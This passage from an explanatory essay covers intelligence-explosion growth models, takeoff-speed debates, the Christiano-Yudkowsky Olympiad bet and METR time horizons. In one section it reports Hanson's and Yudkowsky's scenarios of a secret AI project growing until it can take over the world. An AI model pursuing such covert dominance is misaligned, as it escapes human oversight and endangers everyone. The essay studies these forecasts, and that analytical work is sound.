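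Thorstad is doubtful mainly because good ideas become harder to find, much as someone fishing in a pond catches the careless fish near the surface first and then waits longer and longer for the rest. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

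He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only about ten times faster. New computers require mines, factories and power stations, and these take time to build however clever the designer is.

Benthall looks for limits on a single ability, prediction, and lists four ways a system could get better at it. It could calculate more accurately, but not beyond perfect accuracy. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better assumptions, but it can't intelligently improve them before it has any data. It could get better data, but only by interacting with the world. This is a good argument against the idea that a sealed program could become ever more intelligent by thinking about itself. But Yudkowsky's explosion includes buying computers and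 building better ones. The existence of a limit also doesn't show that it is close, and Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limits of physics.

Supporters of the intelligence explosion argument can accept that ideas become harder to find. As Thorstad acknowledges, Tom Davidson and David Roodman had already included diminishing returns in their models of rapid growth. If every fish caught paid for more people to fish, the total catch could keep rising even as each fish became harder to catch. The chip industry kept Moore's law going by increasing its research effort as fast as research productivity fell. It had to hire people to do this, whereas AI systems that do research could add to the effort themselves if there were enough computers to run them.

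Thorstad's argument is also much stronger against some kinds of intelligence explosion than others. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His example of a bottleneck still leaves AI research ten times faster, enough to fit a decade of progress into a year. That would count as an intelligence explosion by GovAI's rough definition (years of progress in months), though not by the definition Thorstad is attacking. Even if growth eventually slowed, a government would have only a year to respond to a decade of progress.

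In the forty-five years between Good's article and Chalmers's naming of its crucial premise, the argument led to predicted dates that passed without an intelligence explosion, and to very little measurement. It did lead people to the right question, which is how the returns to AI research change as the process continues. Words alone can't answer that question, because better AI can make research easier while earlier discoveries make it harder. To find out which effect was larger, researchers had to quantify both, and they began by writing growth equations with terms they could measure.

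## The intelligence explosion as a growth equation

The simplest growth equation for an intelligence explosion links the speed at which AI improves to the level it has already reached:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the level of AI on some measure, dA/dt is how much that level rises per unit of time, and k is a constant. The outcome depends on the exponent p:

- If p is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls.
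- If p is exactly 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth.
- If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

Bostrom's three cases correspond to p = 2, p = 1 and p = 0. This notation doesn't show which case is right, because nobody can observe p directly. Economists made more progress by expressing p in terms of quantities they had already tried to measure in other industries.

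### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for research that can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 52%. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, once technology has doubled, its growth rate is about 29% lower with the same researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. It stayed steady in Jones's model because the number of researchers kept growing.

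AI could make that number grow much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for their efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers a company can run on a given amount of computing power. The research workforce is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. If computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling harder by a factor of 2^β.

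The table shows what happens if λ is 0.6 and β is either slightly below or slightly above it:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent p | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Each doubling takes | 7% less time than the last | 7% more time than the last |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 7.5 times as long as the first | 14 times as long as the first |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold gain) | 11 times as long as the first | 42 times as long as the first |
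| Infinitely many doublings | About 15 times as long as the first | Never completed |

The two cases differ completely in the long run but much less early on. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes about seven and a half months in one case and fourteen in the other, and a government would struggle to keep up with either pace.

### The same threshold as a ratio

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) express the threshold using a ratio, r, which is λ/β in Jones's terms. r is the number of times AI software doubles in capacity when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

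They illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doublings need:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if ideas run out quickly | Time taken | Papers needed if ideas run out slowly | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
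| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Progress slows if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last, and accelerates if it needs fewer than twice as many. Ideas become harder to find in both cases. If nothing stops the acceleration, the equation reaches infinity after eight months. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same threshold to restate an old argument over whether AI would "foom" or "fizzle".

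Two people can agree on the ratio r and still disagree about how quickly progress would accelerate, because the pace also depends on the individual values of λ and β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. If researchers never duplicated work, λ would be 1, and with the same r each doubling would take 11% less time.

### Estimates of the returns to research

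People can estimate r before AI automates any research, because r also applies to human researchers. If software has improved at a steady rate, r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In one of Eth and Davidson's rougher examples, the efficiency of a typical algorithm improved 28% a year, while measures of the US programming workforce grew about 7% a year. This gives an r of 4, though they warn that the estimate's assumptions are questionable.

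Their better estimates come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure how research effort turns into ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several later ones and adds a new estimate:

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
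| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values both above and below it. The measurements also differ from the quantity in the equation. The computer vision estimates use the number of authors or papers as a measure of research effort, and they track the cost of training a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running one.

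Eth and Davidson then adjusted for things the data left out. They thought that improvements made after the main training might double r, and that new abilities, rather than more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computers, which a software-only explosion would lack. These adjustments are judgements, and together they matter about as much as the measurements. Eth and Davidson put the probability of an explosion on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%, assuming people don't intervene. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up from the same research group, Forethought, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

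Ho and Whitfill (2025) doubt even their own figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", a design used in language models that was inspired by work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and computers of AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth rate of research effort and so raise the estimate of r.

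The numerator is no more certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of the progress may have come from better training data. If so, r may partly measure how quickly companies collected good data, which extra AI researchers might not be able to speed up as easily.

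### Whether a shortage of computers would stop it

The equation assumes that a company with twice as many AI researchers has twice as much research labour, even if it has no more computers for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

They examined how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If computers and researchers could easily replace each other, companies should have shifted heavily towards computers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one replaces the other. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, the amount of computing per employee rises by σ%.

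If σ is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce computers, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, the supply of computers caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

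They got opposite answers from the same 27 yearly observations. When they measured research computing in units of calculation, σ was 2.58, above 1. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Calculations had become much cheaper, but the largest models had grown so quickly that each full-scale experiment cost more. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of calculation or a certain number of full-scale experiments.

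The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year and final training runs 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed, the second result could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to holding the number of full-scale experiments fixed. The first result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to tell whether the true value is above or below it.

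Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could get around a shortage of computing power by checking experiments for mistakes before running them, stopping them as soon as the result is clear, and learning more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson also argue that more efficient software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but this holds only if the experiments stay the same size. If a company uses its efficiency gains to build better models, and has to test new ideas on models nearly as good, a full-scale experiment takes up as much of its computing power as before.

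Between the two extremes, extra researchers might help without fully replacing computers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. On the standard assumption for this middle case, more researchers would provide only the remaining third of the benefit from more research effort. This divides every estimate of r by three and puts all of their central estimates below 1, including the one for language models.

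### Acceleration without infinity

In the standard equation, any p above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord argued in August 2026 that this combines two kinds of growth. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising without limit, and singular if the growing quantity would reach infinity by a finite date. Growth can be super-exponential without being singular. If dA/dt = A × log A, for instance, A grows doubly exponentially, as Kurzweil expected knowledge to, but is finite at every date.

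Such equations are unusual when every improvement feeds back instantly. But improvements take time to feed back, because a company has to train a new model before the model can do any research. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. With instant feedback, A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and infinity after a year. If the gains feed back only once a year, A rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This growth is extremely fast, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit into any period and each step adds a finite amount.

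Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, and proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains, added together, eventually exceed any limit.

Enormous gains per trip around the loop can't make up for trips that shorten too slowly. If successive trips take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite by any date, even if each trip multiplies it by a trillion. If they take 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on, infinitely many trips fit into two years, and A becomes infinite even if each trip adds only one point.

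Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next, meets both conditions. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already made the argument in 1985, with the same total of 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Hans Moravec later showed that the speed doesn't have to grow exponentially. The total time is still finite if the tenth generation of computers is 100 times as fast as the first, the twentieth 400 times and so on, but it is infinite if the tenth is only 10 times as fast and the twentieth 20 times.

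Eth and Davidson had considered something similar for training AI systems. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many runs would finish within 20 months. They recognised that a company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, leaving less for better systems, and that r might then fall below 1.

Ord doubts that generation times could shrink towards zero. Some loops are already very short, such as one in which an AI improves the software tools around it, but they cover only a small part of AI research and would probably run out of improvements quickly. Designing a better training method takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks a plausible explosion would start at the speed of human research, grow super-exponentially while AI shortened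 the loop, and then settle into a much faster exponential until it approached some limit.

Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth unless people already know the form of the equation. Suppose a measure of AI's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times its starting level after a year but would never become infinite, though someone who knew only the standard equation might conclude that it would. An r above 1 is therefore only limited evidence of an explosion to come.

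The condition that λ exceeds β still separates accelerating progress from slowing progress, but it no longer implies that infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 times the length of the first. Few people believed in infinitely many doublings anyway, so the correction mainly undermines dates that forecasters get by calculating when a curve becomes vertical. Ord thinks that even a single tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, could be dangerous, so the correction is not reassuring about safety. It also identifies generation time as something new to measure, and Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report it.

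### More researchers or better researchers

The equation made explicit Good's unstated premise that gains don't become too hard to find. But it also made it easy to miss that Good wrote about machines becoming more intelligent, whereas A in these models is efficiency. The AI workforce grows because the same computers can run more copies, each of which may be no more capable than earlier ones. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was the better option.

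It may not be a lower bound if the workforce lacks some essential ability. Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to stay on topic, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that if researchers were interchangeable units of labour, some number of first-year computer science students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

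Tadepalli's model therefore treats capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, separately from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. An explosion requires each to improve quickly enough for its own version of r to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out shortages of computers for training and experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

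Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that twice the efficiency means twice the workforce. They ask instead how much efficiency gains improve an AI's abilities, and how much those abilities help with research. Whether an explosion follows depends on the answers, and they roughly calculate that the feedback is currently below the threshold. They also allow for AI that improves rapidly at designing algorithms but not at other valuable work, which a single A can't represent.

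These models have at least clarified which measurements would help. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover, which would directly test whether good researchers can manage with less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for their own research, although the size of the AI workforce depends on that spending.

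## Fast and slow takeoff: a definition and a bet

The growth equations describe what happens once AI does the research. Much of the argument over fast and slow takeoff is about what happens before that, namely whether weaker AI will transform the world first and whether one project could leave all the others behind. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

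### What each side expected in 2008

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team built computer tools to help it build better ones, and in 1968 it showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team then lost most of its funding and broke up in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few insights, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

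Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. Engelbart's team improved its tools but not the brains using them, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own program would improve the intelligence making the improvements. He expected such an AI either to run out of improvements quickly or to "foom", their word for improving itself extremely fast. He thought anything in between would take an unlikely coincidence.

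Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. But Hanson also thought the world economy might start growing a hundred or a thousand times faster after a transition of several years, with many competing owners of AI sharing and trading improvements. To him "the real sticking point" was whether one project could grow that fast alone.

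Yudkowsky cared less about speed than his reputation suggests. Hanson described his scenario as a takeover within about a week, and Yudkowsky replied that his argument would still work if the takeover took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

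Hanson and Yudkowsky were both wrong about how powerful AI would arrive. Hanson expected emulations of human brains to come first, and Yudkowsky expected programmers with deep insights into intelligence to write the AI by hand. Instead, companies trained neural networks on vast amounts of data. That fits Hanson's view that AI would improve mostly by accumulating content. But the networks learned the content themselves, which fits Yudkowsky's view that intelligence was about being able to learn. Neither point settles whether an AI that could redesign itself would outgrow the rest of the world.

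### Christiano's definition

Christiano moved the argument to world output, which statisticians already measure. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Matthew Barnett's catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives Christiano's exact wording, which adds that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A fast takeoff is one in which this doesn't happen.

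The four years have to end before the single year begins. If the two intervals could overlap, nearly every one-year doubling would qualify, because output would also have doubled over the four years ending with that year.

World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore include the fastest sustained growth the world economy has ever had.

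Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and he thinks a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as expecting that AI able to produce 50% annual growth will probably come years before AI able to produce 100%. Yudkowsky thinks the world could look fairly normal until shortly before an AI is able to take it over. The difference matters for planning because, if Christiano is right, governments would face the most dangerous systems after years of obvious upheaval.

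Even a slow takeoff could feel abrupt to the people living through it. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* asks what happens if AI can replace people at any work and its output triples every year. The table assumes that human output grows by 3% a year and that AI catches up with it in year 4:

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
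| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this is a slow takeoff. If AI output grew fivefold each year, the same calculation would give a fast one. In both cases AI improves along a smooth curve.

The definition can also give odd results when output falls. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, searched economic history for past cases of the fast pattern, using longer intervals. One case narrowly fails to qualify. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. However, it had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it declined between 1100 and 1300. Christiano anticipated a similar difficulty when he offered Yudkowsky a bet on rapid growth, so he excluded growth that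 was merely a recovery from something like a pandemic.

### How the words misled people

The word "slow" led many people to think Christiano expected powerful AI to arrive late. He did expect it later than some others, but that was a separate opinion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff might well reach superintelligence sooner, because people would use each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. In a sudden takeoff, AI would contribute little to its own development until near the end. Yudkowsky objected to a graph of Christiano's in which both kinds of takeoff reach superintelligence at about the same time, because the date depends on how hard superintelligence is to build, which is part of what they disagree about.

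People also confused speed with continuity. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Some people called the takeoff in Tom Davidson's model slow, even though AI went from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and became significantly superhuman within another year.

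A third confusion is between what AI can do and how much the economy uses it. If regulation and habit kept companies from using AI much, even steady improvement could count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition. Kokotajlo once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% under Christiano's definition.

World output can also fail to reflect a great deal of progress in AI. If AI made half of what people buy ten times cheaper without changing the price of the other half, and people kept buying the two halves in the same proportions, their money would buy about 1.8 times as much. If AI made the first half ten thousand times cheaper instead, their money would buy 2.0 times as much. The second AI is a thousand times better at cutting costs, but output is only 10% higher.

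Barnett compiled his catalogue because people who argued about takeoff often turned out, when he asked, to mean something unexpected. Here are five of the meanings:

| Whose meaning | What it measures | What counts as slow, soft or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's | How unevenly projects grow | No project gets far ahead of the rest |
| Bostrom's | Clock time from human level to far beyond humanity's combined ability | Decades or centuries |
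| Christiano's | World output | A four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling |
| Tobias Baumann's | The share of economic activity that AI carries out | The share rises gradually |
| Barnett's | Departure from past trends | AI stays roughly on trend |

A two-year takeoff could be slow for Christiano and "moderate" for Bostrom, who reserves "fast" for minutes, hours or days. By Hanson's measure, it could be fast or slow. Someone who thinks world output will never double in a year expects neither a fast nor a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, so Barnett added a category called "no takeoff".

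Attempts to rename the positions have had mixed success. Barnett preferred "continuous", but critics pointed out that a continuous curve can be extremely steep, and that whether a change counts as continuous depends on which past trend a forecaster extends. Someone extending the growth of the 1700s would have found the 1800s discontinuous. Others have suggested "smooth" and "sharp", and *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* uses "gradualism" and "catastrophism". These terms avoid suggesting that Christiano expects a leisurely change, but they leave unclear whether the smooth change is in AI's abilities, its use, or its effect on the economy.

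Clearer definitions wouldn't end the argument. Sarma and colleagues find that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement in AGI forecasts, but that people who share definitions and information still disagree substantially.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

If sudden jumps are common in the history of technology, a sudden jump in AI should be less surprising. Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, therefore searched for past jumps and measured each one by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of progress, large if it equaled at least 100, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

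They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Many belonged to the same event or were doubtful because the earlier trend was unclear. As Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported, ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. The table shows some of the largest jumps in speed across the Atlantic. The telegraph figure comes from *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress* and the others from AI Impacts (2015):

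| Year | Event | What crossed the Atlantic faster | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | Military cargo | 1,465 |
| 1858 | First telegraph cable | Short messages | 2,085 |
| 1919 | First non-stop flight | Military cargo | 351 |
| 1957 | R-7 ballistic missile | Military cargo | About 500 |

The size of a jump in years depends heavily on how slow progress was before it. The missile travelled about 35 times as fast as the best aircraft on the same list, but its jump was much smaller in years than that of Columbus's ships, which averaged 5.8 knots. Large jumps on this scale don't always transform the world.

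The count doesn't show how often technologies jump, either. AI Impacts chose areas where it suspected a discontinuity, so it was likely to find more of them than a random sample would. Although the ten events don't give the probability of a jump in AI, they do show that large jumps happen, so anyone who calls one impossible is mistaken.

A more useful question is why some technologies advanced suddenly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares three technologies. Guns improved through many small inventions and were at first worse than crossbows in some ways. Powered flight came suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons came suddenly because a chain reaction doesn't happen until everything needed for it is in place. AI now attracts too much effort and money to resemble early flight.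 Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it resembles fission, and they can't settle that from the history of bridges and ships.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano offered an economic bet, which would have tested that disagreement most directly. He gave a 25% chance that before 2045 the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years because of automation. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

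Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students with six problems over two days. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano published the terms early in 2022, with credibility rather than money at stake. He put the probability at 8%, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds and revising his first guess considerably. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

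Christiano scored the bet in bits. One bit doubles the odds in favour of one side, so the score is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit towards Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits towards Christiano

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold, and to 52% for Christiano without one. The imbalance is fair because both had said that gold was unlikely, but it also means that neither could expect to learn much from the bet. Averaged over the two outcomes, the better forecaster would gain only 0.04 to 0.05 bits of evidence in their favor. Reaching odds of ten to one would have taken roughly 65 to 80 independent bets of this kind.

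Christiano was modest about what a win would show. He first wrote that a gold should give Yudkowsky twice his own weight as a forecaster. A reader objected that this was far too strong, given how little time the two men had spent on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, and he moved the sentence to a footnote. He also said that a gold should move him less if it came without a solution to the hardest problem.

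In July 2025 experimental systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Neither solved the hardest.

Some readers still disagreed about whether the bet was over. Christiano's terms required an AI built before the contest, working under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition for machines. Yudkowsky had predicted only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, and suggested testing it on old problems that the AI had not seen. One reader thought the announcements didn't yet meet the terms but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, and another thought they met Yudkowsky's wording. Yudkowsky won by his own wording, which is the better guide because the dispute was about what AI would be able to do.

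### What the gold medal tested

The medal was a noisy measure even of mathematical ability. Before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) called medals "a fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four problems, which would have been enough for gold in three of the previous ten contests. If four had been enough in 2024, the argument over terms would have started a year earlier, because the programs took several days, while contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

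Christiano had hoped that the hardest problem would be a cleaner test, and gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving it under the same conditions. He warned in 2022 that this test could also mislead, because brute force can solve some problems that defeat nearly everyone, including certain functional equations. In 2024 AlphaProof solved such a problem, which almost no contestant had managed, with a long and tedious analysis of cases. The result would count against his forecast if AlphaProof had met the time limit. Christiano had said he would accept the loss of credit if brute force solved the problem, though he considered it a bit of a technicality.

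Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 problems happened to be a poor test. The systems solved five problems that Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rated between 5 and 25 for difficulty. He rated the sixth 50, a rating he had given to only two other problems since 2000. A Google system had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof's hardest success in 2024 was rated 40. The contest therefore had no problems between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability would have shown. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, since the systems had one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a gap.

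This is a good argument about what people learned in July 2025, but the bet dates from early 2022. Gold was much less surprising by the time of the contest. Weeks earlier, Epoch AI's writer had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of it if Google released its results. Anyone who had agreed with Christiano's 8% in 2022 still had to explain how AI had progressed so far in under four years, even if no single step was startling.

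The result supports Yudkowsky's forecast more than it supports his framework. A small prediction market on the question opened when Christiano published the terms, and it soon stood at about 40%. Someone who adopted that probability would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits, a larger margin than Yudkowsky's over Christiano. One reader who took Yudkowsky's side in 2022 said his reasons were probably different from Yudkowsky's, and thought that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%. Their view that ordinary progress in machine learning would be fast explains the medal better than either framework does, and it is compatible with a smooth takeoff.

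Progress toward the medal also looks gradual. AI went from four problems to five in a year, and a third company, Harmonic, solved the same five as Google and OpenAI with a system that writes formal proofs. One project pulling far ahead of the others would have been a better sign of the world Yudkowsky described in 2008. He can reply that his argument is about what happens after an AI can substantially improve itself, and that companies might stay level until then. That reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to the medal. Someone could consistently have agreed with Yudkowsky about the Olympiad and with Christiano about takeoff, so even a clear prediction with a known result can be a weak test of the framework behind it.

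## Time horizons and AI 2027: forecasts with dates and numbers

The Olympiad bet concerned one contest, but in March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure that forecasters could follow from one model to the next, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

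### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the length of tasks it couldn't time reliably.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
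3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, which makes b about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 13% chance on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon and puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

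A two-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the AI can work alone, and when AI systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

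### The trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a summary of the work, METR (2025) extrapolated this trend and predicted that in under five years AI agents would independently complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

The trend looked steeper after METR revised its tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

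| Models released | Old set (170 tasks) | New set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is a weak test of the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, much of the change came from the new mix of tasks. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% on the new set and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed.

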